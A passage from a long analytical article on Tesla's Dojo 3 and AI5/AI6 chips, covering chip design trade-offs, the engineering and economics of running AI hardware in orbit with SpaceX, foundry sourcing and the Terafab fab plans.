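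Dojo 3 may lose the first Dojo's main strength, the speed of its links. According to SemiAnalysis, each D1 could move about 8 TB per second in and out. The descriptions of D3 don't mention links between packages or a wafer-sized tile. If Tesla connects D3s the way other companies connect their chips, it gives up D1's one big lead. If it keeps the old links and adds HBM, D3 could be better than either design, but also expensive. How D3s will be linked is the most important thing Tesla hasn't disclosed, along with the chip's speed, memory capacity, manufacturing process and date.

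### Is D3 an SI chip under another name?

Musk has changed his account of how D3 relates to the inference chips. After closing Dojo in August 2025, he wrote that Dojo 3 arguably lived on as a large number of SI6 chips on a single board. The advantage he saw was less network cabling, according to Abdullahi's *Tesla Ends Dojo Supercomputer Project, Focuses on Next-Gen AI Chips* (2025). By January 2026 he was writing "AI7/Dojo3", as Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports. He now paired Dojo 3 with SI7, the generation after SI6, and assigned SI6 to robots and data centres.

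If the slides are genuine, Dojo 3 can't be a board full of SI6s. Tesla plans to use low-power memory in SI6. HBM needs different circuits at the edge of the die, so Tesla can't simply attach it to a finished SI6.

Tesla seems more likely to reuse the design of its TRIP accelerators in separate dies for D3 and SI7 than to use one processor die for both. Chiplets would make sharing a die easier. AMD, for example, uses the same processor dies in desktop and server products and combines them with different dies for the memory connections. But this approach would add packaging costs to the robot chip, which Tesla designed SI5 to avoid. Tesla's factory plans also suggest separate chips. According to S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin*, one plant would make a chip for cars and Optimus robots, and another would make a chip for data centres in space.

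Tesla also intends to train on the inference chips. In October 2025, Musk said that any surplus SI5s could go into Tesla's data centre, Teslarati reported. In early 2026, he said that SI5 and SI6 would also work for most training, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Next AI Chips Are Being Built for Space, Musk Says* (2026).

SI6 shows the limits of this plan. Its 144 GB would hold the whole training example above, but at roughly 1,000 GB per second it would need 128 milliseconds to write and read back the intermediate results. It would therefore barely beat an A100 from 2020, however fast its arithmetic. The example is harsh, since SRAM would absorb some of the traffic and many jobs store less. Still, the result fits Musk's description, "pretty good for training", and shows the kind of delay that D3's memory is meant to reduce.

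### Building or buying

Musk argues that Tesla can build simpler chips than Nvidia because it has only one customer. This argument works best for a car or a robot, where Tesla knows the software, the power limit and the cameras. It is weaker for training, because Tesla's researchers want to try new kinds of networks, and those increasingly resemble other companies' networks. D1 was a training chip whose specialisation became a handicap.

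A conventional D3's main advantage would have to be lower cost, which depends on volume. Suppose Tesla spends $1 billion designing the chip and its software, and each chip then costs $20,000 less to make than an equivalent Nvidia chip costs to buy. Tesla would break even at 50,000 chips. The same $1 billion spread over the 3,000 D1s in the first planned ExaPOD would have added more than $330,000 to the cost of each chip.

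SemiAnalysis recognised this problem in 2021 but thought Dojo would be worth the money anyway if it brought self-driving cars forward by even six months. That is a good argument for buying more computing power, but it justifies Tesla making its own chips only if that is faster than buying them. Making D1 wasn't faster. Tesla had been designing data-centre chips since about 2018 and took roughly five years to reach volume production, and it could train on Nvidia's chips in the meantime.

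Google and Amazon show that a company can do this successfully. Peake reports that Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and that Anthropic runs its models on more than a million Trainium chips. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found in late November that Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's TPUs match or beat Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 on the cost of generating text. They also write that software is no longer a huge challenge for Trainium. This weakens one of the old objections to Dojo.

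But these results are for inference, and Google and Amazon rent their chips to customers, which gives them far more volume than Tesla would need for its own training. They also developed several generations of chips, while Tesla stopped after one that reached production and lost many of the people who had built it. A large order from SpaceX could solve the volume problem, but it wouldn't restore the lost experience.

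The supply argument for Dojo has also changed. In 2023 Musk wanted Dojo because Nvidia couldn't deliver enough chips. D1 needed little scarce memory because it did most of its work in SRAM. D3 needs HBM, which Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon order in much larger quantities. In a memory shortage, Tesla might have to wait behind the companies it hoped to stop depending on, even if its chip design is excellent.

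For training on the ground, Tesla would probably do better to buy most of its chips and use spare SI5s and SI6s where they are good enough. Owning the design still gives it a lower price if volumes become very large, and some leverage when it negotiates with Nvidia. Musk has said since January that he wants to run D3 in orbit, and that may be the better reason to build it. Power and cooling work differently there, so a chip designed for an ordinary data centre may not be the best choice.

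## What would it take to run Dojo 3 in space?

Tesla could run D3 in orbit without any new physics. A satellite that supplies 100 kW to its chips needs about 245 square metres of solar panels and 120 square metres of radiators, which is large but buildable. Cost and the lack of repairs are harder problems than size. D3 is also a training chip, and training needs far faster links between satellites than inference does. Tesla hasn't published a launch date or a satellite design for D3, so any calculation has to assume a generic satellite.

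### The word on the slide

The slide's exact English wording is uncertain. Tom's Hardware took "space" to mean outer space, while ServerNews translated it into Russian as "occupied space". But ServerNews also expected at least some versions of D3 to resist radiation.

On 18 January 2026 Musk wrote that "AI7/Dojo3 will be space-based AI compute", in a post that TechSpot reproduced. That can only mean outer space, and if the slide is genuine, "space" most likely means the same there. Reading the slide's "space" as floor space isn't absurd, because Tesla advertised the first Dojo partly as a way to save floor space, and D3's design would also pack a lot of computing into a small area.

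### SpaceX's satellites

Tesla has no rockets, so D3 would presumably fly with SpaceX. SpaceX presented its first computing satellite, AI1, in June 2026. According to *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* (James, 2026), the satellite is wider than a Boeing 747, supplies its chips with 120 kW of power, or 150 kW for short periods, and can carry different makes of chip.

SpaceX wants to build these satellites in a factory called Gigasat. *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (Uko, 2026) reports a goal of 1 GW of space computing a year by late 2027, and Musk's remark that 100 GW may be possible by 2030. At 120 kW each, 1 GW a year is about 8,300 satellites, or 23 a day. SpaceX was more cautious in a filing with the US financial regulator, saying it expected to start deploying such satellites "as early as 2028", according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher,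 a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The filing is the better guide because a company can be held liable for what it tells investors there.

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio frequencies in the United States, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites under the name Starmind. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), they are to be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km. The satellites would be slightly wider than a 747, so Starmind probably uses AI1 or something close to it.

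The licence requires SpaceX to have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, 10 per cent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The first deadline is very easy to meet, but the last would require launching 500,000 satellites in two years, or almost 700 a day, plus replacements for those that wear out. The approval is therefore weak evidence of how many satellites SpaceX will launch.

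So far SpaceX has chosen Nvidia's chips for orbit. In August Musk said that the company would use only Nvidia's processors "because they are the best", and that an adapted version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system would go to space in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX will exclusively use Nvidia GPUs*). In November, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* relayed a SemiAnalysis report on Kessel, SpaceX's own version of that system, which is intended partly for orbital data centres. Kessel replaces the usual cable assemblies between the chips with an 84-layer circuit board.

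This is a clear change from January, when Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk restarts Dojo3 space supercomputer project* described Dojo 3 as a machine built without Nvidia's help. But SpaceX could still switch to D3 later because AI1's payload is exchangeable.

### Power

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the sun. Solar cells that convert 30 per cent of it produce 408 watts per square metre, so a satellite needs 245 square metres of cells to generate 100 kW, slightly less than the area of a tennis court.

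Cheaper panels need more area. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's paper on orbital data centres, estimates that a SpaceX Starlink v2 mini internet satellite gets about 28 kW from 105 square metres of panel, assuming 22 per cent efficiency and cells that cover 90 per cent of the panel. At that rate, AI1 would need about 445 square metres for its 120 kW. A strip 70 metres long would have to be a little over 6 metres wide, which fits AI1's reported size.

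The choice of orbit matters as much as the cells. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends up to about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow and needs heavy batteries to keep working. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit flies above the line between day and night, so it almost never enters the shadow. The orbit has to turn by about one degree a day to keep facing the sun as the Earth travels around the sun. At the right altitude and tilt, the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbit at this rate, so the satellite needs almost no fuel to stay aligned. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a panel in such an orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy a year as one at mid-latitude on the ground.

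At the 1,800 to 2,300 watts reported for each Rubin, the 72 in a Kessel rack would draw 130 to 166 kW, more than AI1 can supply continuously. SpaceX could run them more slowly. As a rule of thumb, power grows with the cube of clock speed, so cutting a chip's power by a quarter slows it by only about 9 per cent. Slowing D3, whose power consumption is unknown, would also be sensible.

### Heat

On the ground, air or water carries heat away from a chip. A satellite is in a vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Smith is right that orbital data centres need no cooling water, but attributing this to the cold of space makes cooling sound easier than it is.

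The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

*P* is the heat radiated in watts, *A* the surface area in square metres, and *T* the temperature in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity *ε* ranges from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfectly black surface.

A radiator at 300 K (27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or 413 watts, from each square metre of surface. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so 100 kW of computing needs 242 square metres of radiating surface. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so the panel needs an area of about 120 square metres, half that of the solar cells.

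A hotter radiator can be much smaller because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The table uses the same emissivity and two radiating faces. In the last column, the radiator also absorbs 100 watts per square metre on each face, a made-up total for sunlight reflected from the Earth, the Earth's infrared radiation and heat from the solar panels.

| Radiator temperature | Panel for 100 kW, no absorbed heat | Panel for 100 kW, some absorbed heat |
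|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 159 m² | 234 m² |
| 27 °C | 121 m² | 160 m² |
| 57 °C | 83 m² | 99 m² |
| 77 °C | 65 m² | 75 m² |

Engineers can't raise the radiator's temperature indefinitely, because the chip has to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow between them, and a powerful chip needs a large difference. HBM makes this harder because it stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away faster in the heat. The memory usually has to stay below about 100 °C, while the processor beside it produces most of the heat. The 3D stacking planned for D3 would add to the problem.

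Weight is a bigger problem than area. A radiator has to spread the heat over its whole surface, usually through pipes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. Google put a small prototype for its orbital computing programme, Project Suncatcher, into orbit on 1 October 2026. Travis Beals, who leads the programme, told NPR that the radiators are among its heaviest parts.

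According to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026), the prototype has about a kilowatt of solar power and four of Google's TPUs, which it runs for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. The satellite's body can absorb heat during each run and radiate it slowly during the pauses. A kilowatt over 15 minutes is 900,000 joules, enough to warm 50 kg of aluminium by 20 degrees. A commercial satellite can't rely on such pauses because it has to run its chips all day to make money.

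### Radiation

Charged particles from the sun and deep space leave charge in a chip's insulating layers. This charge builds up over the years until the transistors stop working properly. A single particle can also flip a bit immediately, without lasting damage.

Google measured both effects before its launch. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, and its server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a complete language-model workload on them. They expect a dose of about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year in a dawn-dusk orbit behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium, or 750 rads over a five-year mission.

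The HBM began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. Everything else on the chip still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose in the test. Lasting damage is therefore manageable for this chip, and the HBM limits how much radiation it can take. D1, which had no HBM, might have lasted longer in orbit than D3.

Flipped bits are a bigger problem. The table shows error rates at 150 rads a year, calculated from Google's doses per error. The last column is for a cluster of 10,000 chips, a moderate size for training a large model.

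| Fault | Dose per event | Events per chip and year | Interval in a 10,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the results | 17 rads | 8.8 | 6 minutes |
| HBM error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rads | 3.4 | 15 minutes |
| Crash of the chip | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | 29 hours |

These rates are low for inference. At one answer per second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect about one answer in 3 million to contain a silent error, and the error does not carry over to the next answer.

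Errors in a training run carry forward into later steps. Suppose a weight has the value 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. If a particle flips the last bit, the weight changes by less than 1 per cent, which hardly matters. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent, the weight becomes about 170 trillion trillion trillion. When the chips average their corrections, the error spreads to every copy of the network. Software can easily detect a number that large, but a moderate error may go unnoticed and make the model slightly worse. Google's researchers write that the effect on training needs further study.

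HBM errors are easier to notice, but they also waste time because the run has to go back to its last saved state. If the cluster saves its state every five minutes and takes two minutes to restart, it loses four and a half minutes per error on average. With an error every 15 minutes, the cluster would lose almost a third of its time. A cluster of 1,000 chips would lose only about 3 per cent.

Tesla could reduce these losses in D3's design. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data, for example eight for every 64, which let the chip repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. A stronger code can repair more but leaves less memory for data. The chip can use checksums to check its arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the input (5, 6), which gives 17 and 39. It also multiplies the sum of the rows, (4, 6), by the same input and gets 56. Since 17 and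 39 add up to 56, the result is probably right. With 96 rows, this check adds about 1 per cent to the arithmetic.

Adding more shielding gives only limited protection. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kg per square metre and stops the slower particles, but the proton beam in Google's test could pass through 18 mm, and cosmic rays go much further. Starmind's highest orbits, at around 1,000 km, also receive more radiation than the 650 km orbit Google is considering.

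Google's results don't apply directly to D3 either. Chips used to become less sensitive to radiation as manufacturing processes advanced, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend ends at about the 5 nm class. Tesla would have to test D3 itself in a radiation beam, and the company is not known to have a finished chip.

### What has already run in orbit

Data-centre chips work in space, at least in small numbers. The start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and demonstrated one of Google's AI models on it, according to NPR. Google followed with the Suncatcher prototype, which returned an AI response in late October 2026. *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls it the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit.

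These flights show that the chips can survive a launch and then be used to answer questions, but not that many chips can work together for years. A launch shakes individual components with up to 50 to 100 times the force of gravity. Google hopes to operate its prototype for one year and plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the link between them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a review that includes case studies of computers in orbit, concludes that software for such systems has to handle changing connections, power and temperatures, and recover from faults.

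### Why training is harder than inference

A satellite that only answers questions needs very little bandwidth. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so a laser link of 100 billion bits per second, about the fastest on commercial satellites, could carry 2 million answers a second.

During training, the chips exchange corrections after every step, and a network with a trillion weights produces 2 TB of them. A link that carries 100 billion bits per second would take 160 seconds to send them once, and the chips would spend most of that time waiting. Exchanging corrections less often reduces the delay but can make the training less effective.

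A large training run can't avoid this by fitting on a single satellite. If each satellite carries 72 chips, like a Kessel rack, a run on 100,000 chips needs about 1,400 of them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the satellites would need links of around 10 trillion bits per second, a hundred times today's best. At that speed, the exchange in the example would take 1.6 seconds. Even these links would carry only about a quarter of what a D1 tile could send across one edge.

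Google's solution is to fly the satellites close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a telescope twice as far away catches a quarter of the light. Over 5,000 km, the beam spreads to a radius of at least 95 metres, and a 10 cm telescope catches 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fast equipment used in data centres sends 24 colours of light through one beam, at 400 billion bits per second each, and needs about 150 times as much light, which limits the distance to about 300 km. At distances below roughly a kilometre, several beams fit side by side between two satellites, which multiplies the capacity again. So far, Google has sent 800 billion bits per second each way over a short distance in the laboratory.

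Agüera y Arcas and colleagues sketch a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The satellites follow slightly different orbits, chosen so that the group changes shape twice per revolution without drifting apart. They need only a little fuel to correct for Earth's uneven gravity.

This arrangement would leave little room between satellites as large as SpaceX's. If two of them are 75 metres wide and their centres are 100 metres apart, the gap between them could be as little as 25 metres. They could also shade each other's panels and absorb each other's heat. SpaceX could space them a kilometre or more apart and still have one fast beam per pair, but then many would have to pass data through their neighbours, as in the first Dojo.

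*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) divides the work similarly, with satellites flying separately to provide computing close to users and clusters flying in formation to serve as data centres in dawn-dusk orbits.

Tesla would also have to send up the video from cars that it uses to train its driving software. The best link between the ground and a low orbit, which NASA demonstrated in 2023, carried 200 billion bits per second. At that speed, a satellite in view of a ground station for ten minutes could receive 15 TB, so 1,000 TB of video would take 67 passes in clear weather. Training a language model on text would be easier, because text takes up far less room. If SpaceX uses D3 in orbit, it is therefore more likely to run SpaceXAI's language models there than Tesla's driving networks, and more likely to do inference than training.

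D3's HBM would make it suitable for running language models. But the slide calls D3 a training chip, and Tesla has not said whether it will use D3 for training in orbit.

### What it costs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared the cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power with the cost of buying a kilowatt on the ground. A Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kg, or about 20 kg per kilowatt, and lasts five years. At the same ratio, a 100 kW computing satellite would weigh about 2 tonnes.

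| | 100 kW for five years |
|---|---|
| Launch at $3,600 per kg, the price the researchers use for Falcon 9 | $7.4 million |
| Launch at $200 per kg | $410,000 |
| Electricity for a US data centre | $285,000 to $1.5 million |

At today's price, launching the satellite costs at least five times as much as the electricity it replaces. At $200 per kg, the two costs would be comparable. This comparison leaves out the building and grid connection that a data centre needs on the ground, and what SpaceX would spend on building the satellite. The 2-tonne estimate may also be too low, because an internet satellite doesn't carry radiators and shielding for a rack of AI chips.

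The researchers expect launch prices to reach $200 per kg around 2035. They assume that the price will keep falling by about 20 per cent each time the total mass launched doubles, as it has since SpaceX's first rocket. When Falcon Heavy was introduced, the price was $1,800 per kg and the total mass launched was 400 tonnes. Cutting that price to a ninth would take almost ten doublings, which would bring the total to about 370,000 tonnes. To launch that much, SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, would have to carry 200 tonnes per flight and fly 180 times a year for ten years. The researchers stress that the forecast depends heavily on its starting point.

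SpaceX would pay its own launch cost rather than the market price. If it can use each part of a Starship ten times, that cost could fall to $60 per kg or less, and launching the satellite in the example would cost around $120,000. This is the best economic argument for SpaceX in particular. The saving is smaller if the satellite takes space that customers would have paid more for, but not if the rocket would otherwise have flown with that space empty.

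SpaceX's production goals would require many flights, however. The 1 GW goal is ambitious. At 20 kg per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh about 20,000 tonnes and fill 100 Starships. Musk's 100 GW goal is not credible, because it would take about 10,000 Starship flights, or more than nine a day if SpaceX launches them all between 2028 and 2030.

The chips cost more than either launch or electricity once launches are cheap. Nvidia's AI chips cost $25,000 to $50,000 each, according to a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, so 72 would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Technicians can replace faulty chips on the ground, but a satellite has to keep running without them. If 5 per cent of the chips fail each year, 77 per cent still work after five years, and the average over the whole period is about 88 per cent. SpaceX would have to launch 13 per cent more chips to make up for the loss. At the midpoint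 price of $2.7 million for 72 chips, the extra chips would cost about $360,000, nearly as much as the launch at $200 per kg.

### Is orbit a good reason to build D3?

Musk argues that space is the "only way to scale" computing for AI, because data centres on the ground can't get enough power. NPR reports that opposition to them is also growing, and a satellite needs no grid connection and has no neighbours to object. But if a panel in orbit collects eight times as much energy as one on the ground, a company can get the same energy by installing eight times as many panels on the ground. For 100 kW, this takes about 2,000 square metres, roughly a quarter of a football pitch, plus batteries for the night. Deserts have plenty of room, and technicians can drive there. Moving to orbit also doesn't ease the shortage of HBM, which may limit D3 more than electricity does.

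The lack of repairs is a serious objection. Brandon Lucia, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of maintenance by a factor of 10 or perhaps 100, so "there has to be a big payoff". In SpaceX's favour, AI chips become outdated quickly, and many operators would replace them after about five years anyway. Over that period, spare chips cover most failures at a tolerable price, as in the example. They don't help if a pump, a solar panel or the steering fails, because the satellite loses all 72 chips at once.

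Critics also worry about the satellites' effects on other users of the sky. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the Starmind licence, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Astronomers fear that the satellites will spoil their observations. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted the review to cover pollution from launches and from satellites that burn up on re-entry. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, which leaves these objections unanswered. SpaceX has a better reply to concerns about collisions because it already steers thousands of Starlink satellites, although steering a million would be a very different task.

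The success of orbital computing wouldn't by itself justify Tesla making the chip. The main argument for a special chip is efficiency. Each watt a chip uses in orbit requires about 25 square centimetres of solar panel and 12 of radiator, and adds about 20 grams to the satellite. Tom's Hardware quoted a comparison between SI5 at 250 watts and Nvidia's H100 at 700. Using 450 fewer watts per chip would make the satellite about 9 kg lighter. At $3,600 per kg, that would save $33,000, about the price of an Nvidia chip. On the ground, the same reduction in power would save $1,300 to $6,800 in electricity over five years.

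But at a launch price of $200 per kg, the weight saved is worth only about $1,800, plus the savings from building smaller panels and radiators. Orbital data centres make sense only if launches become cheap, and cheap launches remove much of the benefit of an especially efficient chip. Nvidia can also strengthen error correction and lower clock speeds in its own products. If SpaceX launches Vera Rubin in 2027, Nvidia will have experience in orbit before D3 exists.

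Tesla does have time. Beals told NPR that he doesn't expect computing in space to be cheaper than on the ground within the next five years, even though he has every reason to be optimistic. If he is right, D3 won't be late for this market even if Tesla doesn't finish it until the early 2030s. It would still have to beat whatever Nvidia and Google are launching by then on both price and performance per watt.

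## Who will make the chips, and when?

TSMC and Samsung are to make SI5, and Samsung alone is to make SI6. Tesla and SpaceX also plan their own factory, Terafab, but neither chip depends on it. SI5 should reach volume production between April and the end of 2027. SI6 could follow in the first half of 2028 if everything goes to plan, though late 2028 or early 2029 is more likely. The 2029 to 2030 date in coverage of the slides comes from journalists, not Tesla. D3 has no date, and the only indication of who might make it is the earlier report of Samsung silicon and Intel packaging.

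### Why SI5 has two versions

Tesla can't send the same drawing of SI5 to both foundries. Its engineers write code that describes what each circuit does. Software then translates the code into logic gates from the foundry's library, places the gates and draws the wires between them. TSMC's and Samsung's libraries differ in gate size, wiring rules and transistor type. In TSMC's 3 nm process, the electrode that switches a transistor covers three sides of an upright silicon fin, while in Samsung's 2 nm process it surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. Musk gave this reason in a November 2025 post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, in which he wrote that the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently".

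He added that Tesla's software should work identically on both versions. That is realistic, because both layouts come from the same design code and should produce the same results bit for bit. But the two versions may run at different speeds. If TSMC's could run at 2.5 billion cycles per second and Samsung's at 2.3 billion, Tesla could run both at the lower speed and give up 8 per cent of the faster chip's speed. It could also let the speeds differ, but then it would have to check that its software meets every deadline on the slower chip.

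The second version needs its own layout, masks (the plates that carry the pattern for each chip layer) and testing. The masks alone cost tens of millions of dollars for chips this advanced. Some circuits, such as those that exchange data with the memory, depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors, so engineers have to redesign them for each foundry.

In return, Tesla gets more chips than it could safely count on from one American plant, and Tom's Hardware points out that it can also make the two foundries compete on price. Tesla also gains a fallback, which is useful because the two plants have different weaknesses. Musk said in October 2025 that Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, had "slightly more advanced equipment" than TSMC's in Arizona, but TSMC has more experience of making chips reliably in large numbers. If Samsung had trouble, though, TSMC would need spare capacity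 to help, and the extra wafers would take months to make.

The two versions are also at different stages. Musk announced SI5's tape-out, the handover of the finished design to the factory, in April 2026. Around July, James Kim, an engineer at Samsung's foundry business, wrote on LinkedIn that the Samsung version had also taped out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. The article concludes that TSMC's version was several months ahead.

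This probably explains why sources disagree about when volume production will start. EconoTimes gives April 2027, while IT之家 gives the second half of that year. A chip typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, so TSMC's version could be ready in April 2027 at the earliest, and Samsung's between July 2027 and January 2028. If both sources are right, Tesla will depend on TSMC alone for the first few months.

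### SI6 and the Samsung contract

Tesla's contract with Samsung for SI6, signed in July 2025, is worth $16.5 billion and runs until 2033. Samsung had already made HW3 for Tesla, in a 14 nm process, and then SI4.

In November 2025 Musk said that both foundries would make SI6 as well as SI5. By April 2026 he was assigning SI6 to Samsung in Texas and the later AI6.5 to TSMC in Arizona, according to Mujtaba. This split means Tesla needs only one layout for each chip, but it has no second source for SI6, so a problem at Samsung would hold up the chip until AI6.5 arrives.

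Electrek reported in the spring that SI6 had slipped by about six months because too few chips from Samsung's 2 nm process worked, which moved mass production to the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. A low yield makes each good chip more expensive. If a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 140 chips, each good chip costs about $210 when 67 per cent of them work and about $360 when 40 per cent do. A foundry can sell chips at the lower yield, but either it or its customer has to bear the extra cost, so both have a reason to wait for the yield to improve.

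According to Electrek, the contract initially gave Tesla about 16,000 wafer starts (blank wafers entering production) a month, and Tesla has discussed raising this to about 40,000. At the assumed $20,000 per wafer, $16.5 billion buys 825,000 wafers, or a little over four years' supply at 16,000 a month. That fits the analysts' forecast in Notebookcheck's *Tesla AI6 chip on Samsung 2nm process may first go to Optimus* that mass production will begin in 2028 and output will peak from 2029 to 2032.

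At 94 working chips per wafer, as in the earlier example, 16,000 wafers a month would give Tesla 18 million SI6 chips a year, and 40,000 would give it 45 million. A million Optimus robots with one chip each would use about a twentieth of the 18 million. The rest would have to go into cars and data centres. Fitting all 18 million with 144 GB each would take about 6 per cent of the world's annual memory production. Tesla may therefore run short of memory, or of machines to put the chips in, well before it runs short of wafers.

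### Terafab

Musk thinks the foundries can't make enough chips for him. At Tesla's 2025 shareholder meeting, he called chips and electricity the company's main constraints and suggested building a "gigantic chip fab", according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Floats ‘Terafab’ as Tesla’s Next Big AI Chip Bet*. Tesla and SpaceX announced Terafab in March 2026 as a $25 billion project, and Intel joined in April. According to Yu's *Inside Terafab* (2026), the project is meant to secure computing capacity for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI.

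By August, the plans called for 100 million square feet (about 9 square kilometres) of manufacturing space and an initial investment of $16.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The complex is meant to make processors and memory, and to package and test them on the same site. Few companies do all of this, and none of the partners has recently made advanced memory in volume.

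HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed in October that Terafab would license Intel's 14A process, while Musk's team would build and run the plant. 14A stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, and the process is a generation beyond the 2 nm class. Licensing a process that Intel has already developed could save Terafab years of research. However, the licence doesn't provide a trained workforce, and chipmaking processes often have to be adjusted for each new plant.

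TSMC might also help. HardverFokusz.hu describes talks in which TSMC would not license its process, but might advise on construction and maintenance and, in return, rent some of the plant's capacity. Musk later said that Terafab was committed to running the plant itself (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*).

#### The dates

On a SpaceX conference call on 20 October, Musk said that Terafab's research facility in Austin should have a working test chip in about May or June 2027. The chip will contain SRAM, which suits testing because it consists of the same small cell repeated millions of times. When a cell fails, engineers can locate the defect exactly.

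Volume production is to follow in the third or fourth quarter of 2028 at the main site in Gibbons Creek, Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Musk called the dates "very aggressive" and said he put "big error bars" on them. Cherney quotes him as saying that volume production by then is "at least in the set of possible outcomes".

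The schedule allows about two and a half years from the announcement to volume production, but Cherney notes that advanced factories in the United States can take three years or more to build. Samsung announced its Taylor plant in November 2021 and was still preparing to install equipment there in 2026, according to EVWire. Samsung had slowed that project partly for lack of customers, a problem Terafab does not have, but Samsung also had decades of experience.

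Terafab also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. An analyst asked Musk on the call whether SpaceX had ordered any. He didn't answer directly, but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries. HardverFokusz.hu had already cited reports that orders to ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron were under way.

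On 3 December, 快科技 relayed reports that Terafab was showing signs of delay, but gave no new date or cause. It also quotes Musk's doubts about the schedule, but he expressed those in October, so they don't confirm a delay since then. A delay would not be surprising. EVWire had earlier described plans for a pilot line of 3,000 wafers a month, with the first silicon perhaps in 2029.

#### One terawatt a year

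Terafab's long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing power a year, measured by the electricity the chips would use. Each year's chips would draw about twice as much electricity as the United States uses on average.

At 500 watts per SI5 chip, roughly the middle of the reported range, a terawatt would take 2 billion chips. With 94 working chips per wafer, Terafab would need about 21 million wafers a year, or 1.8 million a month, not counting wafers for memory. Outlook Business reports a target for Terafab of only 100,000 to 200,000 wafer starts a month, which would produce 56 to 113 gigawatts of chips a year, at most about a ninth of a terawatt.

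The reported capacity falls far short of the terawatt goal, and the announced money falls even further short. According to EVWire, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimate that the goal would require $5 trillion to $13 trillion in capital, at least 200 times the $25 billion announced in March. The goal is best read as an ambition for a later decade. The smaller plans matter more to Tesla. Even the pilot line of 3,000 wafers a month could supply more than 3 million SI5-sized chips a year if it reached a normal yield.

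#### Why SI6 is not in the plan for Terafab

According to 快科技, Tesla doesn't expect to make the 2 nm SI6 at Terafab on Intel's 14A, even in the 2030s. In March, Outlook Business still expected Terafab to focus on SI5 and SI6, but the slides don't support this.

This makes sense because moving SI6 to 14A would require another complete layout, and by the time Terafab had a stable process, Tesla would want to use it for a newer chip. Mujtaba reported in April that Tesla aims to move its production to Terafab eventually. Both statements can be true if the move starts with SI7, which Musk has called "more adventurous" and suggested might need a different factory.

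### What Tesla promised and what happened

The table compares the dates that Musk or Tesla gave, or that the press reported as their plans, with the status in early December 2026.

| Milestone | When stated | Date promised | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI5 in cars | June 2024 | Second half of 2025 | In no car yet |
| SI5 ready | Before July 2025 | End of 2025 or early 2026 | Moved in July 2025 to the end of 2026, then to 2027 |
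| SI5 design finished | July 2025 | Already finished | "Almost done" in January 2026; tape-out in April 2026 |
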